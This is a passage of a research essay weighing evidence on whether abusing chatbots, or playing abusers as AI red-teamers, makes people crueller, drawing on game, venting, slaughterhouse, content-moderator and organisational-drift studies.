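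Kühn and colleagues tested everyone before the eight weeks, at least a day after the last session, and again two months later. Their 52 measures covered aggression, empathy and attitudes to rape, among other things. One was a scale of moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people switch off their own moral standards. Only three of the 208 comparisons showed a significant change for the worse in the players of the violent game. Chance alone would produce about ten significant results, counting changes for the better as well as for the worse.

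This is probably the closest existing test of whether practising simulated cruelty changes an adult, and it detected no effect. But only 77 people completed the eight weeks, and Kühn and colleagues calculated that the smallest effect they could reliably detect was about r = 0.16, twice the adjusted estimate from Prescott and colleagues. The study counts against a large effect but can't settle the dispute about effects of 0.06 or 0.08. Detecting an effect of 0.06 in a simple comparison of two groups would take about 2,200 people. Players of *Grand Theft Auto* can also drive around for hours without hurting anyone, so the amount of cruelty each participant practised is unknown.

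### Newer studies of games

Recent studies have tried to separate differences between children from changes within the same child. If aggressive children like violent games, the children who play most will also fight most, even if the games have no effect. Researchers learn more by checking whether a child becomes more aggressive after a period of playing violent games more than he usually does.

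David Lacko and colleagues did this with Czech adolescents, following them from the age of 11 at six-month intervals over two years. They found little sign of harm, but Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data and disputed that conclusion. In their reply, *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026), Lacko, Machackova and Smahel say that only one within-child result in the reanalysis supported a harmful effect, a drop in empathy after more violent play. It disappeared when they adjusted for the children's initial aggression. They argue that both analyses found only selection, meaning that children's aggression affected which games they played, not the reverse. This is one side's account of an unresolved dispute, and they concede that some of their own results changed with how they scored the games.

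Other researchers still report harm. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, a 2025 study of pupils at one Chinese junior high school, found that aggression and exposure to violent media each predicted the other over a year. It calls the relationship causal, which is too strong a claim because something else, such as trouble at home, could have caused both.

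Participants' beliefs about a study can also distort its results. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some people that the researchers hoped to show that violent games increase aggression, and told others that the researchers hoped to show no effect. Habitual players appeared less aggressive when they thought the researchers were trying to prove harm. Testers who play abusers for a living might respond the same way to a survey about whether the job has made them callous.

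### Getting used to violence without acting on it

A person can come to react less to violence without behaving any differently, and research on games gives some reason to treat these as separate effects. A re-evaluation of the meta-analysis behind the American Psychological Association's 2015 position on violent games, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, found a negligible link with aggressive or helpful behaviour. The link with desensitisation was stronger, though weak methods seemed to have inflated the results.

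Physical measurements of habituation are inconsistent. According to the review *Kill the Enemy*, some experiments found weaker heart-rate or skin responses to violent images after people played a violent game. Others compared violent and non-violent versions of the same game and found no difference. For *Desensitized gamers?* (2023), Miedzobrodzka, van Hooff and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 56 boys as they looked at photographs of hands, some of them in painful situations. The boys' responses were unrelated to how much they usually played violent games.

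Even clear evidence of desensitisation would not show that people had become crueller. A surgeon gets used to cutting into people without becoming cruel. Similarly, if a tester is upset by a model's pleas in her first week and hardly notices them by her tenth, she has become habituated to the pleas. The results on games suggest that this usually would not make her slower to help a colleague in tears.

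### Venting

Experiments on venting give little support to the idea that insulting a chatbot is a useful outlet, or to the usual reply that it makes people angrier.

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. It reports effects as g, which is d corrected for small samples, and a negative number means less anger or aggression. Activities that lower arousal, such as slow breathing and meditation, had a fairly large effect of −0.63. Activities that raise arousal had an effect of −0.02. Aggressive activities, such as punching a bag, screaming into a pillow or smashing things in a rage room, had an effect of −0.03, and the true average could plausibly lie between −0.12 and 0.05. Seven results on punching or kicking an object averaged −0.13, which was not statistically significant.

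So venting is a poor way to reduce anger, but these experiments don't show that it makes people angrier. A Scientific American account of the research sensibly advises readers to save their money instead of visiting a rage room, but these figures suggest that a visit does the typical customer little harm beyond the cost.

The effects varied a lot around the average. Activities that raise arousal lowered anger in everyday settings (−0.17) but tended to increase it in laboratories (0.26). They also increased it among students (0.33) and lowered it among everyone else (−0.18). Most of these results come from studies of exercise, not venting, so they are weak evidence about shouting at a chatbot. But they suggest that an experiment on student volunteers could make venting look worse than it is.

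Kjærvik and Bushman conclude that people control anger best by calming the body. But *Effects of different types of physical exercise interventions on aggressive behavior*, published in 2026, found that exercise programmes reduced anger in children and teenagers with an effect size of 0.64, as much as the calming activities did. So the raised heart rate is probably not the only reason punching a bag doesn't reduce anger.

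People may believe in venting because it feels good. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* argues that players of violent games mistake an improved mood for a drop in aggression. A user who feels better after insulting a chatbot could be making the same mistake, and may be no gentler with people afterward.

Venting in these experiments serves much the same purpose as everyday chatbot abuse, but a chatbot can apologise, unlike a punching bag. If an apology makes an outburst feel justified, shouting at a chatbot could do more harm than shouting into a pillow. Venting experiments can't test this because the test requires a target that answers.

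### People who abuse animals

In 1999, Arnold Arluke and colleagues used criminal records to check whether cruelty to animals comes before violence to people, as Hogarth assumed when he drew Tom Nero. They compared 153 people prosecuted for abusing animals in Massachusetts with 153 neighbours of the same sex and similar age. The abusers were about five times as likely to have a record of violent crime, but the animal abuse was no more likely to come before the violence than after it.

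The abusers had also committed more property and drug offences. Hurting animals doesn't teach people to steal, so a general tendency to break rules or hurt others explains the whole pattern better than practice does. Prosecution records miss what people did as children without being caught, so the study can't rule out that early cruelty did some damage. It does show that two kinds of cruelty could be strongly associated even if neither causes the other.

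### People who kill animals for a living

Slaughterhouse workers are a better test, because most take the job for the wages and not because they enjoy hurting animals. People have long suspected that the work brutalises them. *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?* quotes Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, in which men who crack the heads of cattle all day get into the habit and hit their friends and families too.

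In 2009, Amy Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the idea using crime figures from 581 rural and small-town US counties for 1994 to 2002. They compared slaughterhouses with industries that had similar workforces and injury rates but worked on inanimate materials. In *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment*, Slade and Alleyne (2021) review this study and another that used data from 2000 for 248 counties.

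Counties with more slaughterhouse employment had more arrests in total and more arrests for rape. In the study of 248 counties, slaughterhouses were associated with 22% more arrests overall and 166% more arrests for rape. Neither study found a link with murder or aggravated assault from 1997 onwards, although Fitzgerald and colleagues found one with violent crime in earlier years. They also found that fewer people reported rapes where more slaughterhouse workers lived, even though the police made more arrests for rape.

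If killing animals made people violent, assault should be among the first crimes to rise. *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?* nevertheless concludes that slaughterhouse work predisposes people toward violent crime, which goes well beyond these results. The studies also compared counties rather than individuals, so nobody knows whether the men arrested worked in a slaughterhouse or only lived near one.

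Some smaller studies examined the workers themselves. Slade and Alleyne describe an Australian survey in which 26 slaughterhouse workers scored higher than farmers on physical aggression and hostility. Those who handled the carcasses scored highest, followed by those on the kill floor. If killing itself made workers more aggressive and hostile, one would expect the kill floor workers to score highest, but with so few people the order may be due to chance. In Turkey, 43 slaughterhouse workers reported more anger and hostility than butchers, who cut up animals that are already dead.

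Interviews can show how workers themselves understand the change. In *Slaughtering for a living*, a South African slaughterer says that he has a short temper, and that after killing hundreds of cattle nothing would stop him from shooting one person. This is the clearest first-hand description of habituation in this research. Other workers in the same study blame exhaustion. They say they come home too tired to help their wives and then quarrel with them. Someone who tests AI systems could also come home irritable from exhaustion, which any tiring job can cause.

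### Selection and causation

Slade and Alleyne conclude that the research can't show whether slaughterhouse work harms people or attracts people who were already struggling. People with criminal records have few jobs to choose from, and slaughterhouses tend to be in poor areas where more people have mental health problems.

Selection also happens when people leave. In one of the reviewed studies, 46% of female poultry workers had symptoms of depression at the start, and both that rate and the number of women taking part fell over the next five years. Some may have adjusted to the work, while the most distressed may have left. Similarly, if everyone on a red team who hates playing an abuser transfers within a year, those who remain will look hardened even if the work has changed nobody.

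If cruel people simply seek out cruel activities (selection), they should differ from others before they start, and the difference should not grow with practice. If the activity makes people crueller (causation), people assigned to it at random should change. Kühn and colleagues found no such change, and Lacko and colleagues interpret the Czech data as fitting selection better than causation. Arluke's records do not show the sequence that causation predicts. These findings don't rule out a small causal effect, but they mean that the raw difference between people who abuse chatbots and people who don't is almost certainly larger than the effect of the abuse.

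Slade and Alleyne found much more consistent evidence that slaughterhouse workers suffer from depression and anxiety than that they become violent. An employer has reason to prevent these harms even if the workers treat everyone else as well as before.

### Small lies that grow

*Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge, That Illuminate Social Processing* describes an experiment by Neil Garrett and colleagues on how repetition affects dishonesty. Participants in a brain scanner estimated how much money was in glass jars of pennies, and in some rounds they gained by giving a false estimate. Their self-serving lies grew as the experiment went on, while activity fell in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. A larger fall in response to one lie predicted a larger increase in the size of the next.

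The second link depends on this mechanism, in which a weakening reaction is followed by a worse act. It may explain how a user's insults could get nastier over an evening. But the participants lied for money, and the escalation occurred when the lies benefited the liar. The closest parallel is therefore someone who gets a reward, such as a laugh, from each new humiliation, rather than a tester who is paid the same whatever the model replies.

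The experiment also doesn't show that people who told bigger lies about pennies became less honest about anything else, so it bears on the second link but not the third. Brain activity can fall for mundane reasons, such as boredom with looking at jars, so this one experiment is weak evidence for a theory of moral decline.

### How alike the practices are

The table scores how closely each practice resembles the mistreatment of AI systems on the five features, where 2 means very like, 1 partly like and 0 unlike. Purpose has two scores because a user who habitually insults a chatbot has a different purpose from a tester who plays an abuser at work.

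| Practice | Realism | Agency | Response | Repetition | Purpose: insulter / tester | Total: insulter / tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent games | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 / 0 | 7 / 6 |
| Venting on objects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 / 0 | 5 / 3 |
| Abusing animals | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 4 |
| Slaughterhouse work | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 / 2 | 4 / 6 |
| Lying for small gains | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 |

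These scores are judgements, and adding them up assumes that all five features matter equally, which they may not. Games get only 1 for agency because pressing a button is less like hurting someone than writing an insult is. Slaughterhouse work gets 0 for realism because the animals really die. If realism matters most, games are the comparison to rely on, even for testers.

Violent games are the best comparison for people who habitually insult AI systems, and they are also the best studied. For people who test AI systems, games and slaughterhouse work are equally good comparisons, but this is less helpful because the research on slaughterhouse work is much weaker.

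### A plausible range

Nobody has measured the lasting effect of abusing AI systems on how people treat one another, so any figure is a judgement. For adults who abuse a chatbot regularly for months, a reasonable range is r = −0.03 to 0.10, with a best guess of about 0.03.

The top of the range is the adjusted estimate from Prescott and colleagues, raised slightly because typed insults are closer to real mistreatment than anything a player does with a controller. The bottom allows for a slight outlet effect, about half the largest that the venting experiments have not ruled out. The best guess lies between the overall figure from Drummond and colleagues and the figure from their best samples.

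Suppose that equal numbers of employees regularly abuse a chatbot and never abuse one, and that in an ordinary year 5% of those who never do receive a complaint about harsh treatment of a colleague. The best guess is that the habit would raise this share to a little over 6% among those who regularly abuse a chatbot, with a range from about 4% to about 10%.

For testers, the top of the range should be higher, perhaps 0.15, because the slaughterhouse studies are too weak to rule out an effect of that size. Both ranges are for lasting changes. Effects within minutes may be larger, as some of the chatbot experiments found, but could fade by the next morning.

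An effect of 0.03 would be practically impossible to notice inside a company, because detecting it reliably would take about 8,700 people, far more than any red team employs.

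## What the work does to people who test models for a living

Researchers who study people who test AI systems for a living mostly look at whether the work hurts the testers, and rarely at whether it makes them hurt others. Either effect can occur without the other. One tester may be upset by what she typed and still be as gentle as ever with her children, while another may feel fine but no longer care when people plead with him.

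### The jobs

Four kinds of work regularly expose people to hostility toward models or to its results. Red-teamers write some of the hostile messages. Data labellers sort text and images, including abusive ones, into categories that developers use to train models. Content moderators decide what material to remove from online platforms, and some of that material is now AI-generated. Model welfare researchers, who study whether models have interests that matter, sometimes stage rejection or assign hopeless tasks and read the model's responses. None of the studies below included welfare researchers, so any conclusion about them has to be inferred from the other three jobs.

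Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 moderators, labellers and red-teamers in the summer of 2023 and found that 37% did more than one of these jobs. Of the nine who red-teamed, four did only that. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content and 1.5 hours at a stretch, while most respondents spent 30 to 40 hours a week. Red-teaming was not yet an established full-time profession then, so these hours may be out of date.

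### A day in an abuser's role

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who red-teamed or worked closely with red-teamers. One of them spends only part of his day playing an adversary. He starts by reading about new threats, then plans tests with colleagues and sets them up. After running the simulated attacks, he analyses the results and writes a report for the departments that have to fix the problems.

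*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps in a tester's work. The tester takes on a persona, such as an online harasser, works out what this person would try, and judges how harmful the model's reply is. She may have to study such people first. One worker interviewed by Zhang and colleagues read white supremacist blogs to learn how people talk there, then went through the material with the team. Testers also play harmless users, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for diet advice.

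Much of this work does not involve mistreating the model. A tester who plays a racist, for example, may be polite to it. Most of the research therefore concerns people who write and read hateful material, and is only indirect evidence about testers who routinely insult the model itself.

A red team could also look hardened because of the people it hires. One interviewee told Ren and colleagues that his company seeks out particularly aggressive users and adds them to its team of professional testers.

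### What red-teamers say about playing a perpetrator

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's moral standards. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 22 workers, seven of whom red-teamed, and concluded that adversarial testing can cause it. They also found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. A red-teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues proposes a motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A red-teamer who believes this may take each success as evidence of something unpleasant in herself.

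Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, think red-teaming carries a risk that content moderation does not, because the tester helps create the disturbing material. They call this work interactional labour and argue for the risk by analogy. Veterans who killed someone in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. In a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment, participants became stressed when they gave shocks to a virtual woman, though they knew she wasn't real. They were less stressed when they could communicate with her only by text, the condition most like using a chatbot.

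Neither Pendse and colleagues nor Gillespie and colleagues collected new data. Both draw heavily on Zhang and colleagues and on a newspaper essay by two testers for what red-teamers experience. The three papers also share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research. Together, they are therefore not much stronger evidence than Zhang and colleagues' small study alone. Six of that study's seven red-teaming interviewees also did other content work, so it is hard to tell which effects came from red-teaming.

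The survey results were also milder than the interviews suggest. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and they rarely reported nightmares or intrusive thoughts. When Zhang and colleagues presented their findings to 14 workers in workshops, moral injury was among the three findings that participants agreed with least. But only one participant identified as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer, so the workshops provide little evidence about red-teamers.

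### Testers before and after a session

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured people's distress before and after red-teaming. The 20 participants were students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, a group many Koreans look down on. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce prejudiced remarks about people like them.

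Participants' distress rose sharply, with an effect size (d) of about 1.1. This d measures change within the same people, so it is not comparable with the differences between groups reported for the chatbot experiments. If the changes were normally distributed, about six in seven participants ended the session more distressed than they began it. Their self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a sense that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 of the 20 said the session was too short.

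One participant was saddened by the model's replies to a successful attack but proud of having completed it. Another was relieved when her attacks failed, because she agreed with the model's refusals. A third felt guilty about writing prompts that conflicted with her values and claiming experiences she had never had.

The participants' guilt is evidence about how playing a perpetrator affects people, but most of their distress probably came from reading insults about themselves. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, and they took the second measurement straight after the task, so the experiment can't show how long the distress lasted.

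Some earlier testers reported little distress. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a 2022 paper on work for Anthropic, reports that crowdworkers generally enjoyed the task, though the survey covered people who reviewed attacks, not those who wrote them. In pilots for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), 106 of the 120 people who tried to provoke a model thought they had not been exposed to harmful language. In one of the project's tasks, 13 of 209 raters said work with such language had affected their well-being more than similar work without it.

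By contrast, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that 62% of people who labelled toxic text felt the work affected them more negatively than similar tasks did. That figure uses each person's most negative answer from several surveys, so it overstates the effect of a typical day. Even so, the gap between 6% and 62% is so large that a job title is probably a worse guide to the risk than what the person reads and for how long.

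### Content moderators

Researchers have studied content moderators in larger numbers. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. They found that 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress and 34% scored at a level associated with clinical depression. An earlier online survey, open to anyone, had found moderate to severe distress in 35%. The company survey is more trustworthy because most of the staff replied, whereas distressed people may have been more likely to answer the open one.

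Moderation can also be better for people than other work. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their well-being had improved.

The most alarming figures come from Kenya, where former Facebook moderators are suing Meta. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reports that a psychiatric assessment filed in the case diagnosed more than 140 people with PTSD and other conditions. According to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, 81% of those assessed had severe or extremely severe PTSD. People who join a lawsuit are not a random sample, so this percentage can't be applied to moderators in general. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) also found PTSD and substance dependency in interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in four countries.

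Moderators often see real people being hurt, while red-teamers mostly read or view generated material. This suggests that most testers have lower rates of distress than moderators. But unlike moderators, testers help make the material they see, which could add to their distress.

### Distress, numbness and cruelty

Distress is by far the best documented of the three outcomes. There is less evidence on numbness, and it is mixed. One worker in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported feeling less empathy and compassion, and another felt both hardened and hypersensitive. A third could no longer watch programmes involving severe violence or crimes against children, which is the opposite of growing numb. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, lists cynicism, desensitisation and detachment among the risks for people who review online content.

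Numbness on the job may help people cope. Pendse and colleagues describe moderators who try to stay emotionally distant from the material at work but sensitive to distressing events in ordinary life. Numbness can also lower the quality of the work. A worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content could impair people's judgement. A hardened red-teamer might mark a cruel reply as acceptable.

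There is hardly any evidence on whether these workers treat other people worse. The Standard reports that some of the Kenyan moderators described marriage breakdowns and a loss of connection with their families. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees recalled a former colleague saying that reviewing AI-generated pornography had affected his sex life. These are serious harms, but a traumatised man may withdraw from his wife without becoming cruel to her. None of these studies collected accounts from partners, children or colleagues of how the workers behaved. As with slaughterhouse workers, there is much better evidence that the job makes people suffer than that it makes them harm others.

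Guilt may even be a sign that a tester has not become callous, because it suggests she still applies her moral standards to the work. If the second link in the causal chain held, her guilt would fade as she got used to the work. So a manager who sees distress fall over six months can't tell from that alone whether the testers are coping better or becoming callous.

Gillespie and colleagues raise the possibility that testers might experience a "loss of self", which researchers have described in undercover police officers who regularly break rules for a good cause. This is still only a hypothesis for testers, but it is more relevant to the worry about character than distress is, because the role would change who the person is.

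### How other professions protect people

Some actors have trouble leaving a role behind. Pendse and colleagues cite actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms. Drama teachers recommend de-roling, in which performers remind themselves who they are apart from the character, and debriefing, in which they talk with others about how the role felt. For red-teamers, Pendse and colleagues suggest using separate accounts for testing and ordinary messages, and thinking of the malicious user they play as another person.

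A surgeon cuts into a patient who has usually consented and stands to benefit, and surgeons meet regularly to review operations that went badly. In US military courses on resisting interrogation, instructors play captors who shout at and humiliate trainees. Rules limit what the instructors may do, and psychologists watch them as well as the trainees, in case someone goes further than the exercise requires. Monitoring the instructors seems especially relevant to red teams, because it addresses the risk to other people and not only the instructors' own distress.

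A stated aim protects people only if they can believe in it. A tester may never hear whether anyone fixed the fault she found, whereas surgeons usually learn whether the patient recovered. One red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that his boss had hinted that the team should let the defenders win. If managers don't want the findings, making the product safer is a poor reason to play a harasser. Pendse and colleagues suggest telling testers which safety features resulted from their work.

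### Which protections have been tested

Most of the advice for red-teamers comes from other jobs, and the studies of moderators mostly tested whether a protection reduces distress.

| Protection | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate role, de-roling and debriefing | Practice among actors | Proposed for red-teamers, without a trial |
| Rotation and varied work | Advice for social workers, and moderators' exposure to distressing content | Daily exposure went with more distress |
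| Peer support | Survey of moderators | Talking to colleagues went with less distress |
| Stated aim and news of results | Workers' own accounts | Some found it rewarding, without a trial |
| Counselling and other well-being services | Survey by Spence and DeMarco | Less secondary trauma among users, but no significant difference in distress |
| Resilience training | 311 moderators followed over time, without a control group | Secondary trauma stayed about the same |
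| Blurred or filtered images | Several studies of moderation | Fewer negative feelings, with no loss of efficiency |

The results on counselling are hard to interpret because people who feel worse may be more likely to seek help. Moderators who worried about confidentiality had more distress and secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering), so a service that reports to managers might put off those who need it most. Many red-teamers may have no service to use, since Ren and colleagues found that most of the companies offered no formal psychological support.

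Rotation has some support despite the lack of trials. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored about the same as those who saw it even less often. If exposure causes the difference, replacing daily exposure with weekly turns would remove nearly all the extra distress, even though more people would be exposed. However, the survey asked how often people saw content they found distressing, and someone already struggling may find more of it distressing.

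*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) surveyed moderators who were given resilience training. The researchers worked for the company that employed the moderators and ran the training. Average secondary trauma hardly changed during the participants' first 16 months in the job, while burnout worsened slightly and satisfaction from helping people fell slightly. But only 131 of the 311 participants completed the third survey, and those 131 had started with a lower average trauma score (20.2) than the others (about 21.8). Some of the others had joined too late for a third survey, but if the rest left because the work upset them, the results make the training look better than it was.

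Savio and colleagues also describe an attempt to cheer moderators up with cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. Moderators with more than two years' experience reported higher stress.

Some protections could reduce distress without reducing the risk to character. A tester told Zhang and colleagues that working from a ready-made list of prompts reassured him because he could tell himself that he hadn't come up with them. This may spare him undeserved guilt. But shifting responsibility onto someone else is also a form of moral disengagement that Bandura described, and a person who gets used to it might do the same when the target is human. De-roling seems safer in this respect because it involves remembering one's own standards.

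Having software send the abuse should reduce any risk of coarsening, but someone still has to read the output. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) warns that reviewers of automated tests face exposure similar to that of people who red-team by hand. Pendse and colleagues add that humans may be left with the strangest and most disturbing cases, which the software handles badly. A company that automates its red team should therefore still limit how much its reviewers read.

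## How a practice among staff becomes an institution's norm

Rotation, debriefing and counselling protect individual testers, but an organisation can become harsher even if each employee stays much the same. New employees may continue a cruel practice that they would never have started themselves.

### How NASA got used to a fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the best-known account of this kind of change by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers at the company that built the rocket boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. They feared that cold would affect the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping. It was 36°F that morning, but the company's managers, under pressure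 from NASA, overruled the engineers.

Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had followed it consistently, though she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers could not observe the O-rings during a flight, so they worked out afterwards what had gone wrong and fixed it. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

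Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal, and poor communication between the layers of an organisation makes this worse. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that engineers and managers "together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on despite continuing evidence of a fault.

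In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Vaughan recalls that a few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan wrote most of the board's chapter, so it is not independent support for her theory.

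Vaughan's theory needs care when applied to a team that abuses a chatbot. An explosion forced NASA to re-examine what it had accepted. If the model feels nothing, the team never gets such a signal, so the drift could go on for longer. Vaughan also chose a case that ended in disaster, but organisations often relax a standard because experience has shown that it was needlessly strict, which can feel the same to the people involved as normalising deviance. A team that stops worrying about the tone of its test logs may have learned that the tone doesn't matter.

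### Three processes that make a practice routine

Vaughan's theory explains how people come to accept a practice, but not why it continues after they leave. In the early 2000s the management researchers Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand proposed that fraud and other corruption persist through three processes, set out in the University of Arkansas paper *Business As Usual*. Institutionalising makes an act part of the routine, rationalising supplies stories that make it seem acceptable, and socialising brings newcomers to take part. Ashforth and Anand think a lasting collective practice requires all three, since without socialising, for example, it would end when the people who started it left.

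Anand describes a large American pharmacy chain that claimed payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Medicare wrongly rejected about 10% of claims and did not correct its errors. A pharmacy official decided to submit every tenth claim twice, reasoning that the company was taking no more than Medicare owed it. Long after he had moved to another firm, the company was still committing fraud every day because data entry clerks, who were not dishonest, kept duplicating every tenth claim with no idea why.

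Jenkins and Delbridge applied the model to a firm whose employees accepted lying as an ordinary part of the job. Lying had been central to the firm's commercial success from the beginning, so nobody had to introduce it quietly. A red team is similar in that management approves of the abuse from the first day. But the amount of abuse the testers write, its purpose and the way they talk about it can still drift.

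### An invented team

Suppose six testers check whether abusive customers can bully a retailer's chatbot into granting refunds it should refuse. After a tester called Owen sends nine insults, the chatbot gives in and his test is complete. He sends five more anyway to see how far it will grovel, and writes in the test log's notes box, "Cried like a baby. Would kick again." Three colleagues add laughing emojis. So far this is one man's joke, and he may only be bored.

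The practice becomes institutionalised without anyone deciding that it should. In April the team leader needs an example for the testing manual and copies Owen's log, because it is the clearest one she has. Testers who follow the manual then send five more insults after they have their result, much as the pharmacy's clerks duplicated every tenth claim. In June somebody adds a "grovel score" to the log form, and the score ends up on a weekly chart.

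When a lawyer from another floor asks about the score, the team has its answers ready: real customers are worse, the chatbot is only arithmetic, and laughing makes an unpleasant job bearable. All of this may be true, but Anand points out that a rationalisation works if the group accepts it, whether or not it is valid.

Many of these excuses are among the eight forms of moral disengagement that Bandura listed: appealing to a worthy cause, using euphemisms, comparing the act with something worse, shifting responsibility to a superior, spreading it across a group, playing down the consequences, dehumanising the victim and blaming the victim. If the model feels nothing, a tester who calls it arithmetic is describing it correctly, not dehumanising anyone. "It's in the manual" and "we all do it" are more worrying, because they work equally well as excuses when the target is a person.

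Priya joins in September and asks why the tests continue after the chatbot has failed. Owen tells her she will toughen up. Ashforth and Anand describe how veterans encourage newcomers to blame their misgivings on naivety, reward them for joining in and praise the behaviour as "aggressive" or "loyal". Veterans make pointed comments to anyone who resists and may later exclude them. Colleagues applaud Priya's first high score at the Friday meeting. She still finds the jokes distasteful, but she writes her notes the way everyone else does.

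The team leader has never made such a joke herself, but she has still contributed. Ashforth and Anand write in their paper that leaders can set an example just by "rewarding, condoning, ignoring" a practice (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Blake Ashforth's*).

By the following spring, Owen has left and the jokes have become normal on the team. Perhaps nobody is any crueller at home. Four of the six might even dislike the jokes but assume the others enjoy them, so a test of their characters would show no increase in cruelty. Then the company asks the team to review transcripts from real customers. The testers use their existing form and give a grovel score of eight to a woman who wrote that she needed her refund to pay the rent.

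### Whether rudeness spreads between people

This explanation depends on people picking up a harsh tone from one another. In 1999 Lynne Andersson and Christine Pearson proposed that rudeness at work can grow in an "incivility spiral", in which people return each other's slights until somebody becomes openly aggressive. They also described secondary spirals, in which people who have been treated rudely are then rude to somebody else.

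Trevor Foulk, Andrew Woolum and Amir Erez tested the second idea in *Catching rudeness is like catching a cold* (2015). *How rudeness spreads like a contagion* (Fradera, 2015) describes the first of their three studies. Ninety graduate students each negotiated with eleven partners, one after another. After each negotiation, they rated their partner's rudeness and chose whether to split sums of money fairly with that partner, keep more for themselves, or spitefully accept a poor prize to leave the partner with nothing. Students who had just faced a rude partner seemed ruder to their next partner, who was then more likely to choose the spiteful option against them. Scientific American's *Rude Behavior Spreads Like a Disease* reports that the effect appeared even when the next negotiation was up to a week later.

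Nobody told these students to be rude, so a student in a bad mood could have judged one partner harshly and then offended the next, which would look like contagion. The other two studies address this problem by controlling what people saw. In one, participants watched an experimenter either politely turn away or berate a latecomer, who was an actor. Those who saw the rude version were later faster to recognise words such as "tactless", but no faster with friendly or aggressive words. In the other, participants watched a video of a polite or rude exchange between bookshop employees and then dealt with a customer's email. The video made no difference if the email was neutral or openly hostile. If the email was ambiguous, those who had seen the rude exchange treated the customer as hostile, while the others gave the customer the benefit of the doubt.

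Surveys of real workplaces show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Greco, Whitson and colleagues (2019), in *An Eye for an Eye?*, combined 246 samples with 96,930 people. Being the target of minor bad behaviour correlated at 0.46 with engaging in minor bad behaviour, and at 0.32 with engaging in severe bad behaviour. On the whole, the link was about as strong whether people retaliated against the offender or mistreated someone else. Most of these studies were not experiments, so they can't establish who behaved badly first, or whether a bad workplace made everyone rude.

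Many people who experience rudeness do not pass it on. In *Will They Strike Back?*, a survey of 204 Israeli employees by Notelaers, Itzkovich and colleagues (2026), about 18 people often experienced rudeness, and only five of them were among the ten who were rude to colleagues most often. The second group may be smaller partly because people remember other people's rudeness better than their own.

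Witnesses may also take the victim's side. *Observing workplace incivility* (Reich and Hershcovis, 2014) reports two experiments, with 60 and 48 participants, in which people who saw someone being rude tended to punish the offender. This is more reassuring about ordinary offices than about Owen's team, because his colleagues saw no human victim to side with.

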